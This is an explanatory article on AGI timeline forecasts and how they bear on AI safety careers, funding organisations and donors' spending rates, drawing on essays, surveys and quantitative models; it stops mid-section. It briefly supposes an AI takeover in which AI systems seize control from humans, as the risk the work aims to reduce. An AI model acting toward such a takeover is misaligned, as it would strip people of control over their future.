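# Careers, funding and organizations in AI safety: what depends on beliefs about when AGI will arrive

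## What are AGI timelines, and who pays for AI safety work?

AI safety is the field concerned with keeping advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Some people in the field test AI models for dangerous abilities or study how to make a model pursue the goals its developers intended. Others work on laws and company policies. Many of them expect the gravest dangers to come from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They disagree, sometimes by decades, about when it will arrive. A student weighing a five-year doctorate against a job, or a donor deciding how much to give this year, has to make some assumption about how soon AGI will come.

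### A timeline is a spread of dates

In AI safety, a person's "timeline" is their probability distribution over when AGI will arrive. People usually quote the median, the year by which they think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. Some quote the mode, the single most likely year, which can be quite different. AGI cannot arrive before today but could arrive very late, so most timelines peak early and then trail off over many decades. The mode therefore falls before the median, and a good deal of the probability lies much later than both.

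Daniel Kokotajlo's timeline is a useful example because he has published it in detail and because people often reduce it to one year. Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI, then founded a forecasting nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, and co-wrote *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which superintelligent AI leads to catastrophe. *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 Forethought essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, sets out Kokotajlo's probability distribution for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The distribution peaks in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

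Giving only the year "2030" leaves out most of this. Ord divides Kokotajlo's distribution by US presidential terms and gets 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. Someone who prepared only for the likeliest term would therefore have about a two in three chance of being wrong. Most people also take "four years" to mean roughly three to five, and they stop trusting the forecaster when the named year passes without AGI. Ord expects this to happen to *AI 2027*, because many news outlets reported an illustrative early scenario as a precise prediction.

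People who quote a single number for their timelines can seem to disagree when they don't. For example, one person might stress that AI could transform the world within a few years, and another might reply that ten to twenty years is more likely. Both statements fit Ord's timeline, which has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of three to a hundred years. Ord advises planning for the whole range.

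### Arrival of what?

Comparing two people's dates also requires knowing what event each person is forecasting. Besides AGI, forecasters use the term "transformative AI", which usually means AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Ord's 2038 date refers to a version of this, AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. A system might pass an AGI test some years before it had effects on that scale. It might also have those effects without ever passing one particular test, such as fine manipulation by robots.

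Small changes in wording can greatly change forecasts of when AGI will arrive. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes a 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Yet the researchers gave only a 20% chance of automating every occupation by 2079, even though occupations are made up of tasks. Some may have been imagining jobs that society would reserve for humans, but it is at least as likely that many had not thought hard about either question.

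Other forecasters don't define AGI. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, closed its October 2026 predictions with the two words "AGI 2027". Benaich grades his predictions each year, and counted two hits, five partial hits and three misses among the previous ten. But this one comes with no test for whether it came true, as Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean essay on whether the prediction can be scored.

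### Where forecasts stood in late 2026

Kokotajlo's published distribution is already out of date, which suggests how unstable these estimates are. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In a July interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he put the full automation of AI research at the end of 2028. In August the AI Futures Project reported little further change. It also clarified that its forecasts describe progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it. Some of its forecasters had already been assuming this, but its own documentation had contradicted it.

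METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November was below 4% in their most aggressive model. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now expect an AI in 2027 that can replace a company's entire human research staff. They put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%, provided that nobody deliberately slows development.

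Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but two weeks later, in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argued that people were updating too quickly. Part of his argument is about how much AI speeds up research. Some of the calculations of this effect used informal polls in which Anthropic staff estimated how much faster AI made their own work, with answers as high as twelvefold. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic should prefer firing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about a similar trade, the median answer was 40% of headcount, which implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times on the same assumptions. He also suspects that Anthropic gave its researchers more computing power for experiments, which would explain some of the acceleration without AI assistance.

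His other main objection, which bears more directly on AGI, is that METR measured progress only in AI research at one company. People with long timelines often accept that AI will automate AI research, but doubt that this will quickly lead to expert ability in other fields, because those fields need data that is slow to collect. METR's numbers are strong evidence that AI research is speeding up, but because they don't cover other fields, they are much weaker evidence about when AI will match experts at everything.

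The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates than Kokotajlo's group. It polled AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) in April and May 2026. Its definition of AGI is strict. A commercial system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Panelists forecast the year in which most of the panel will agree that such a system exists. The median expert gives an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it does, a median date of 2050. Because that date leaves out the other 20%, it isn't directly comparable with medians that cover every outcome. Including the 20%, and treating the panel's median answers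 as a single distribution, puts the even-odds date somewhere between 2050 and 2065.

The table gives the main positions, ordered roughly from early to late.

| Forecaster | What has to arrive | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, Lifland and others, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, with no deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 | Lifland and colleagues |
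| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, early 2025 | A "country of geniuses in a datacenter" | Possibly 2026 or 2027, almost certainly by 2030 | Forethought |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does | Median 2032 | Forethought |
| Users of Metaculus, a forecasting site, February 2026 | A four-part test that includes robotics | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 | 80,000 Hours |
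| Toby Ord, 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038 | Forethought |
| Ege Erdil, co-founder of Epoch AI, a research group | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 | Forethought |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI that does every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 | 80,000 Hours |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | The strict definition above | Median 2050, if before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |

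Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of forecasts, including his own, and the results suggest how much weight each group deserves. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts also guessed too low. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen. Progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. By October, it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

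This record is a reason not to rely heavily on the later dates in the table, especially the 2023 survey's. It is limited evidence, though, because the scored forecasts were mostly about benchmarks and revenue a year or two ahead. Todd also notes that most forecasters, including him, correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment so far.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, observed that even "long" timelines have become short, a point Ord's essay for Forethought discusses. Before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, a short timeline meant ten to twenty years, and people with long timelines saw no sign of AGI in the next thirty. Many firm believers in long timelines now say ten or twenty years. A short timeline now means that AGI is more likely than not within about five years, and a long one that it is more likely than not over ten years away. Someone whose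 median estimate has stayed the same since 2019 may therefore be classified differently today.

### Who does the work, and who pays

The field that debates these dates is small. AI governance, which deals with rules and institutions, barely existed ten years ago, when Allan Dafoe was trying to found it. Ord now counts hundreds of practitioners. With technical researchers included, a reasonable guess for the total is in the low thousands, but any count depends on whether it includes people such as engineers who split their time evenly between safety tests and product work.

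AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind employ their own safety teams. Nonprofits such as METR and the AI Futures Project do much of the outside testing and forecasting. University researchers also study AI safety, often on grants, and some governments have set up institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. A few people move into politics with philanthropic help. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a critical paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp give the example of a fellowship that placed Max Katz with US senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy.

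The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It investigates and recommends grants, and most of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Müller and Spielkamp put its total support for AI safety research at $336 million, but they took that figure from a 2023 overview, so it leaves out the years since.

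The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, comes next among the well-known donors. According to a wiki entry, *AI Futures Project*, the fund gave $34.33 million in its 2025 round, 86% of it (about $29.5 million) to AI safety. Its giving to all causes since 2019 totals $141 million, well under half of what Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety alone by 2023. A nonprofit that loses Open Philanthropy's support therefore has few other sources for a grant of the same size.

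Government and company money is harder to add up. The UK institute's Alignment Project, announced by the British government in July 2025, pools money from governments, companies, venture capital and philanthropy. OpenAI has made grants since 2023 for outside research on controlling superhuman AI. Companies also pay their own safety staff, from budgets that outsiders rarely see in detail. They have the means to outspend the philanthropists. Todd puts Anthropic's revenue in September 2026 at about $65 billion a year. At that rate, it would take in the equivalent of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's entire 2025 round in under five hours.

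Müller and Spielkamp think that work premised on AGI already receives far too much of the available funding. In their view, supporters of this work treat a speculative technology as inevitable, and that assumption then shapes both funding and policy. Most people in AI safety would reject the word "speculative", but they agree that beliefs about AGI affect how resources are used. Someone who expects AGI in three years has reason to skip a doctorate, and a donor who shares that view has reason to spend quickly. Both would see an organization that needs five years to become useful as a poor idea.

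Money and jobs can also influence beliefs about when AGI will arrive. The AI Futures Project, whose forecasts many people in the field consult, has received $80,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. 80,000 Hours discounts the forecasts of company leaders partly because those leaders have to raise funds. Safety researchers may also depend on grants, salaries or company shares whose value varies with how near AGI seems. This could affect what they believe about the date, or only what they are willing to say in public. People in the field disagree about which way the pressure pushes. Some think raising alarm about the next few years brings in money, while others think the largest funders have long made it safer to say that AGI is far away.

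## Why would the date of AGI change what is worth doing now?

A researcher who gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within two years might be right to spend most of her time preparing for that, because the right share also depends on how much her work would achieve if AGI did come that soon. People in AI safety use the word "leverage" for how much good a given amount of work or money would do if a particular timeline turned out to be true. To estimate what a project is worth, she would multiply its leverage in each scenario by the probability of that scenario, then add up the results.

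Forecasts give only the probabilities of different AGI dates. Oscar Delaney writes in *What timelines to act on* (2026) that these probabilities have received far more attention than leverage, although a decision needs both.

### The case for preparing for an early date

Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), an early treatment of the question, mostly favoured waiting. He argued that distant risks are hard to see clearly. Someone who spends ten years on making AI safe might learn that she worked on the wrong part of the problem, or that mainstream AI researchers would have solved it anyway. Ord thought that specialist research done decades ahead could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while an hour spent recruiting might bring in a hundred hours of later work. He made some allowance for research that has to happen in stages,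 but was unsure how early it needed to begin. His advice depended on having plenty of time. In the survey he used, the median expert gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, about 25 years away.

Ord then added a note crediting Owen Cotton-Barratt, a colleague at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, with a major reason to start direct research sooner. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt 2015) gives the full argument. If AGI comes late, many people will have had decades to work on its safety, in a richer world, but if it comes early, only the people already around can help. Extra research does less good the more research a problem gets in total, so an extra year of it is worth more if AGI comes early.

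How much more depends on how quickly returns diminish. Nobody knows how hard it is to make AGI safe, and the answer could be a thousand researcher-years or a million. If each order of magnitude is about equally likely, then going from 1,000 to 10,000 researcher-years adds as much to the chance of success as going from 10,000 to 100,000. The chance of success then rises with the logarithm of the total, and the value of one extra year is proportional to 1 divided by the total. Cotton-Barratt used this to compare work on AI that comes soon (within 20 years) with work on AI that comes later (in the 50 years after that):

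V(soon) / V(later) = [p(soon) / p(later)] × [n(soon) / n(later)] × [r(later) / r(soon)]

Here V is the value of a little extra work, p is the probability of the scenario, n is how relevant today's work will be, and r is all the work, past and future, that the problem gets before someone needs the solution. He asked colleagues for estimates, and their median answers were that AI was 0.22 times as likely to come soon as later, that today's work was 1.5 times as relevant to the soon scenario, and that the later problem would get 10 times as much work. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so extra work on the soon problem was worth about three times as much as extra work on the later one, even though few people expected AI soon.

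This result is fragile. Only five people estimated the ratio of total work, and their guesses ran from 1.4 to 30. Multiplying the lowest guesses for all three ratios gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives about 150. The formula also assumes that work done today doesn't affect how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt tried the opposite extreme, in which all work attracts more work and a 1% boost to the field lasts forever. With logarithmic returns, a lasting 1% boost is worth the same whenever AGI arrives, so the early scenario loses the advantage it had from having less time. On the median estimates, work aimed at the later scenario was then about 1.5 times as valuable as work aimed at the early one. He thought the truth lay between the two models, and that an unusually good opportunity in either scenario would often beat an ordinary one in the other.

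People can also predict the near future better than the distant future. If AGI arrives in 2027, it will almost certainly come from a company that already exists, using methods that researchers can already study, under politicians now in office. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made this argument in a comment on Ord's Forethought essay. He added that early arrival is more dangerous, so he thinks most kinds of safety work can achieve more in that case. Delaney makes the related point that if catastrophe is unlikely overall, much of its probability may fall on unusually early dates. The typical catastrophe would then happen when AGI comes at, say, the 20th percentile of a person's timeline.

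Preparing for an early date also leaves years to change plans if AGI comes late, while someone who prepared for a late date would have no time to adjust if it came early. Greenblatt also expects work aimed at short timelines to stay useful if AGI comes late, and thinks the reverse is less often true. This argument for preparing for an early date is weaker for work that can't be hurried, such as building a movement that takes fifteen years, which needs to start now even if AGI is twenty years away.

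### A worked example

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1,000 people work on AI safety and that the field grows by 20% a year. If AGI arrives after two years, the field will have put in 1,000 + 1,200 = 2,200 researcher-years. If it arrives after ten, the total will be about 26,000. With logarithmic returns, an extra year of work that helps only in the early scenario is then about 12 times as valuable in that scenario as a year that helps only in the late scenario is in the late one. If the early scenario has a 20% probability and the late one 80%, work for the early scenario still has about three times the expected value. Its expected value is higher as long as the early scenario's probability is above roughly 8%.

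Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different answers.

| Change to the example | Which work is worth more |
|---|---|
| None | Early, 3 to 1 |
| Success is worth 50% more in the late scenario | Early, 2 to 1 |
| 5,000 researcher-years of past work also count | About equal |
| The value of an extra year falls only with the square root of the total | Late, 1.2 to 1 |
| The early scenario has a 5% probability | Late, 1.6 to 1 |
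| The extra work enlarges the whole field by a lasting percentage | Late, 4 to 1 |
| Success requires at least 10,000 researcher-years | Late only |

The example counts only work done from today onward, whereas Cotton-Barratt's formula also includes past work. A field that had always grown at 20% a year would have put in about 5,000 researcher-years before the year it reached 1,000 people. Adding these to both totals cuts the early scenario's advantage from 12 times to 4.3, which barely makes up for its lower probability. The case for favoring the early scenario therefore depends heavily on how much old research still applies. If most of it concerned kinds of AI that nobody builds any more, the original ratio of three to one in favor of the early scenario is closer to the truth.

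Cotton-Barratt's companion post for the Global Priorities Project discusses problems that combine a part of unknown difficulty with a predictable part that takes a known minimum amount of work. Returns to the first efforts on these problems are far from logarithmic. In the example, a minimum of 10,000 researcher-years makes early success impossible, so early work has no value. A small minimum instead increases the early scenario's lead. If the first 1,000 researcher-years go on groundwork, the early field has only 1,200 left for the uncertain part, and the lead grows to about five to one.

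Trevor Levin of Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, makes a similar calculation in Multiplier's *Timelines to what* (2026). He starts from when people will make the most important decisions about AI, since many of these will come years before or after any given technical milestone. Greenblatt had roughly estimated that 15% of the importance of these decisions falls before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. Levin multiplied the pre-2029 figure by three and the post-2036 figure by a third to allow for leverage. When the figures are rescaled to total 100%, the share before 2029 rises from 15% to 44% and the share after 2036 falls from 40% to 13%.

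Nearly all of that shift comes from the multipliers, which Levin says are "quite possibly" totally wrong. He adapted them from answers to a slightly different question in an internal Open Philanthropy survey in 2024. With less extreme multipliers of 1.5 and two thirds, the share before 2029 would be 24%, slightly less than the share after 2036. Levin doesn't think the field is far from the split his numbers imply, but they are very little evidence on which to base a large change of plan.

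### The case for later dates

In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor agree that early scenarios are more neglected and more dangerous, but they argue that considering only these two factors leaves out several things that improve with time. They compare scenarios in which AI research is fully automated at the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

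With more time, people who care about AI safety can invest money, recruit and train. The effective altruism movement, which has supplied many of the field's people and donors, gives some idea of the pace. According to *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, a forum version of the same note, the movement's membership grew by 10–20% a year between 2015 and 2020, and its committed money grew by about 24% a year up to 2021, excluding money from FTX, a crypto exchange that later collapsed. People would also understand the problem better by 2035. Researchers have analysed some dangers in depth only in the last few years, such as a small group using AI to carry out a coup.

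MacAskill and Taylor also expect that if AGI arrives late, AI will improve more slowly afterward, because harder advances would delay both AGI and the steps beyond it. Governments would then have more warning. For a while, safety researchers might be able to use large numbers of human-level AI systems to work on the remaining problems.

The most unusual part of their argument is that it considers how good the future would be if an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans, were prevented. Preventing takeover is worth more if that future is good. The value of work against takeover is therefore the reduction in risk multiplied by the expected value of a future without takeover, which may depend on when AGI arrives. MacAskill and Taylor each estimated this expected value as the product of four probabilities. Each probability is conditional on avoiding takeover and the failures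 in the rows above it.

| Chance of… | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding control of nearly everything by fewer than 20 people | 76 / 80 / 75% | 80.1 / 86.5 / 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97 / 96 / 95% | 98.5 / 97 / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values having power | 57 / 65 / 55% | 16 / 19.5 / 13.7% |
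| Avoiding failures to reflect on values or to bargain over them | 50 / 55 / 40% | 34.5 / 41.6 / 40.1% |
| Product, as published | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.043 |

Taylor and MacAskill disagree greatly about how good the future is likely to be, but of 2027, 2035 and 2045, both rank 2035 as the best year for AI research to be automated. Taylor estimates that the future would be 29% better with automation in 2035 than in 2027, and MacAskill estimates 54%, which they summarize as 30–50%. (Taylor's factors for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, but the ranking stays the same.) They rate 2045 below 2035 mainly because of China. Taylor puts the chance that China gains a decisive lead over everyone else at 10% for automation in 2027, 30% for 2035 and 50% for 2045, and both think extreme concentration of power is more likely under Chinese dominance.

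These numbers are too rough to rely on heavily. Most of the gap between 2027 and 2035 comes from the two rows about values and reflection. Taylor calls her numbers in those rows "illegible guesses", and MacAskill felt especially unsure of the reflection row. They had expected later dates to look best, and they say they could have ranked short timelines first if they had made the estimates on another day. Even if the 30–50% is right, on its own it would only reduce the worked example's ratio from three to one to about two to one. It would decide between the two scenarios only if other assumptions, such as counting past work, had already brought them close together.

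### Why researchers and funders might plan for different dates

MacAskill and Taylor conclude from their estimate that someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point if AI research is automated in 2035 should focus on 2027 only if she could cut it by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points in that case. This threshold doesn't account for how likely each date is, which she would have to consider separately. They think experienced researchers and policy specialists who can start immediately may well meet the threshold. A short timeline leaves no time to train newcomers, so people who already know the field are scarce and each of them can make a big difference.

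Money is different because a donor with tens of billions of dollars would struggle to spend it usefully before the end of 2027. New organizations take time to set up, and new staff take time to become useful. By 2035 there would be more organizations to fund, and perhaps as many AI researchers to hire as the donor could afford. MacAskill and Taylor therefore suggest that funders plan for dates closer to 2035. In the worked example, too, a fund that grew as fast as the field would be about six times as large after ten years, enough to turn the early scenario's three-to-one lead into a two-to-one lead for the late one. How fast a donor should spend also depends on other factors, including what investments earn and what others give.

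Their short scenario was almost two years away when they published in January 2026, and is now about one year away. It also looks less unlikely than it did, given the November forecasts by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues. With a year left, the group of people who can help in that scenario is nearly fixed, which strengthens the case for experienced people working on it now. Donors also have less time to spend a large sum well.

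MacAskill and Taylor tentatively favour focusing on long timelines for work that aims to improve the future once humanity has avoided takeover. Such work helps only if there is no takeover, and they think takeover is less likely if AGI comes late. They are less sure how much anyone could achieve by then. Many safety researchers now work at or with the leading AI companies, and the influence this gives them would shrink if governments or Chinese companies came to run the leading projects. Greenblatt doubts that work on improving the future has more leverage on long timelines, and that a large share of the field should do it, though he says he is very uncertain.

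Delaney adds some reasons to plan for later dates that depend on who is acting. Many people in AI safety are young and will have more influence in ten years than they do now. Advocates of regulation may also get a better hearing after the Trump administration. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely may decide that there is real hope only if AGI comes late, and so focus on that case. This is the reverse of the argument about unusually early catastrophes, and which argument applies depends on how high she thinks the risk is.

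On balance, Delaney thinks the reasons to focus on shorter timelines are a bit stronger and suggests planning for about the 30th percentile. On the distribution Kokotajlo had published by early 2026, that would only move the planning date from 2030 to 2028 or 2029. Delaney also suggests that people specialize even if they agree about the probabilities, with staff at AI companies and in key government posts concentrating on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones.

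### A mixed portfolio

Ord takes a similar view of specialization in his Forethought essay, which considers what mix of work the whole field should be doing. He thinks some extra work on early arrival makes sense as a hedge, because that is when the world will be least prepared, and that governments, universities and civil society do far too little of it. He worries that the AI safety community may have gone beyond hedging and be betting on early arrival, though he admits that nobody can easily see everything it is working on.

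If the field bets on AGI arriving soon and it doesn't, the field could be badly placed in 2035. A different president would be in office, today's leading AI companies might have lost their lead, and China might have built a strong chip industry in response to US export controls. High unemployment could have changed what voters want. Strategies built around particular executives and officials would have lost much of their value.

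In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, Ord uses a book as an example of a project that takes a long time. A book takes about five years from planning to real influence, and he gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He says that some five-year projects might lose as much as half their value. He thinks this is still a small loss when a new institution or research field could do 10 or 100 times as much good as the quicker alternative.

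The 80% accounts only for the chance that the book comes too late. Ord acknowledges that the neglect of early scenarios is a separate factor and sometimes a larger one. If work has three times as much leverage when AI arrives within the five years, as Levin assumes for the years before 2029, the book keeps about 57% of its value relative to work that produces results immediately. It would then have to be nearly twice as good to be the better choice. With the twelvefold leverage of the worked example, it would have to be four times as good. A project ten times as good as the alternative is still the better choice in both cases, but one that is only somewhat better is not. Ord guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stick with it about half the time.

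It is unclear whether the field is betting on AGI arriving early. Greenblatt thinks most people should focus on short timelines, so he would consider the bet Ord fears roughly right. Another commenter on the Forethought essay thinks the field hedges badly against early AGI, because much of its research on problems other than alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) would take too long to be useful. Delaney suggests measuring how much effort goes towards each timeline, which would help settle this.

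Feelings could skew the mix of work toward either early or late AGI. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt thought people would avoid preparing for early AI because they hate to look silly, and twenty years of such work would probably look like a waste afterwards. Ord now sees people avoid long projects because they imagine how foolish they would feel if AGI arrived first. David Manheim, commenting on Nesov's *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), complained that people treat the outcome they think most likely as if it were almost certain. Ord proposes that each person pick the period they are best placed to affect, while funders and career advisers check that somebody is covering the others.

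### Do changes in the forecast matter?

Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks people in AI safety spend far too much time on AGI timelines. She argued in April 2025 that they had known for at least two years that the danger was too great and too close, and that most forecasts since then had given them no reason to act differently. Her own proposal, an indefinite pause on developing more advanced models, makes sense whether AGI is two years away or fifteen. She thinks a plan that has to change with every new forecast was probably a poor one to begin with. She had also seen people drop projects that would have peaked around 2029 and lose months looking for faster ones, which usually turned out to be worse. They acted as though work was worthless unless it was finished by their median date for AGI, ignoring what it would achieve along the way and the large chance that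 AGI would come later.

Levin agreed that people plan too much around a single year, but said better forecasts would still be very useful. Most people who could take the most important actions, including many in government, don't yet expect AGI soon, and he thought well-grounded forecasts had already made some of them pay attention.

The worked example suggests when Elmore is right. In its basic form, early work is the better choice at any probability above 8%, so a researcher whose estimate rises from 20% to 25% has no reason to change what she does. If 5,000 researcher-years of past work count, the threshold rises to about 19%, and a shift of a few points either way could change which option is better. New forecasts matter much more to people whose options are close in value than to people with one option far better than the rest.

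Even in a campaign for a pause, some decisions depend on when AGI will arrive. Delaney notes that the current US administration may be unusually unlikely to listen to advocates of AI safety rules, and Ord expects that mass unemployment could one day make slowing AI popular with voters. If AGI is two years away, campaigners have to use whatever support they can get now, but if it is ten years away, they might do better to build up members and money for a time when more voters are on their side.

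## How fast should a donor spend if AGI may come soon?

A donor can invest money this year and give away a larger sum later. But AGI may arrive first, and by then it may be too late for money to make AI safer.

### The value of waiting a year

In the simplest model, money is useless after AGI. If investments return r a year and the chance that AGI arrives during the year is h, then a dollar saved for a year is worth this many dollars spent today:

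(1 + r) × (1 − h)

If a donor earns a 7% return and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving within the year, each dollar held for that year has an expected value of 1.07 × 0.90 = 0.963 dollars, counting money as worthless to the donor once AGI arrives. Waiting a year therefore loses nearly 4%. Waiting breaks even when the annual chance of AGI is about 6.5%. If the chance stayed at that level, AGI would be as likely as not to arrive within about ten years.

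Taken literally, this means spending everything today if h is 7% and nothing if h is 6%. The formula leaves out diminishing returns, which apply within a single year too. Grantmakers fund the best projects first, and researchers can't do ten years of work in one year however much money they get. Once the last dollar spent this year does less than 96.3% as much good as the first dollar spent next year would, the donor should save the rest.

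Suppose that doubling a year's spending always adds the same amount of value, and that the work stays useful until AGI arrives. The best plan is then to spend a share h of the remaining fund each year, which is 10% in the example. The investment return doesn't affect this share, because two effects cancel out. A higher return makes savings grow faster, but it also leads the donor to spend more in later years, so each dollar spent then achieves less. If value instead grows with the square root of spending, extra spending loses its value more slowly and the best share rises to 13%.

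The case for spending now depends heavily on the assumption that money is useless after AGI. If a dollar left over after AGI keeps more than about 35% of its value, waiting a year is worthwhile again even with a 10% chance of AGI.

### A model with research, influence and a warning

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a much more detailed model. They imagined a single funder who controls all the money set aside for AI safety, about $4 billion, and wants to maximize the chance that AGI goes well. The funder decides each year how much to spend on research, how much to spend on influence over AI development, and how much to save. Three equations describe what happens to the money (M), research (R) and influence (I):

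- Change in M = growth − research spending − influence spending
- Change in R = (research spending)^0.3 − 0.03 × R
- Change in I = (influence spending)^0.2 × I^0.3 × c − 0.25 × I

In the model, savings grow by 20% a year at first, roughly the rate at which money committed to effective altruism had been growing. The growth rate then falls towards 8.5%, the historical return on US shares. Annual research output is proportional to research spending raised to the power of 0.3, so doubling spending produces only 23% more research a year. About 3% of existing research becomes irrelevant each year.

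Influence fades much faster, losing half its value in under three years. It also gets more expensive as other groups compete for it, which c represents. Cook and Corlouer guessed that a dollar in 2022 bought 60% as much influence as in 2015, and that it would eventually buy only 2% as much. Existing influence makes it easier to gain more.

Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is, and each can partly substitute for the other. As preparedness rises from a very low level, the chance of success barely changes at first, then climbs steeply and levels off. Cook and Corlouer weighted the chance of success in each year by the probability that AGI arrives that year, applied a 2% annual discount for other catastrophes, and used a computer to search for the best spending schedule.

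The model can also include a "fire alarm", a moment when the funder learns exactly when AGI will arrive and can spend some of the remaining money in a rush. An alarm that let the funder spend 10% of its money over six months improved the result by 36%, and one that allowed 20% over a year improved it by 56%. Cook and Corlouer left the alarm out of their main results, which give these average spending rates for 2022–2030:

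| Chance of success if AGI had come in 2022 | Median AGI date 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (easy) | 25% a year | 18% | 15% |
| 10% (medium) | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| 4% (hard) | 35% | 8% | 5% |

The best rate was therefore at least 5% a year, and as high as 35% in some cases. The effective altruism movement was giving away just over 1% of its capital a year at the time, and Cook and Corlouer put the rate for AI risk at 3% at most. They warned that spending just over 1% could do up to 40% worse than the best schedule. Compared with spending a steady 4% a year, the best schedule did 39% better with a median AGI date of 2030 and a problem of medium difficulty, but less than 2% better with a median of 2050 and a hard problem. Much of the gain came from not letting the fund grow, since the best schedule was usually only 5–15% better than spending exactly what the capital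 earned.

The harder the problem, the faster a funder should spend if AGI is near, and the slower if it is far away. This follows from the S-shaped curve, because a funder who starts on the flat part with decades ahead can save until they have enough money to reach the steep part. Cook and Corlouer found only a few cases in which a funder who expects AGI soon should save in the hope that it comes late.

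The model has about 40 inputs, all rough estimates by Cook, who had spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". One was out of date within weeks. The essay, published in October 2022, counted Sam Bankman-Fried's $17 billion as more than half of the money in effective altruism, and his company, FTX, collapsed the next month. Without his fortune, the movement's money had grown by only 6–7% a year since 2015. Cook and Corlouer had tested slower growth and found that it lowered the best spending rate, but that this rate was still above actual spending.

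In November 2022 Cook added a version that drew nearly all the inputs at random from wide ranges. The best constant rate was 4–6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. This version used few samples, but it is probably a better guide than the 35% figure for a donor who is unsure about the inputs. It also included a fire alarm. Cook expected that removing the alarm would raise the best rate, but in the original model adding one had raised it, so it is unclear how a possible warning affects earlier spending.

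Cook and Corlouer think the model's biggest weakness is its treatment of other people's research. If universities and companies solve the problem anyway, the funder's schedule hardly matters. The model also assumes that the returns to spending stay fixed, although a funder can raise them by helping to start organizations that can use more money later.

### Why another model gives 5% at most

In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, Michael Dickens found much lower spending rates. In his model, nobody knows how much research is needed to make AGI safe. Everyone dies if donors haven't paid for enough research by the time AGI arrives. Otherwise, donors can spend whatever money is left on other good things. Donors choose once a decade how much to spend on research and invest the rest.

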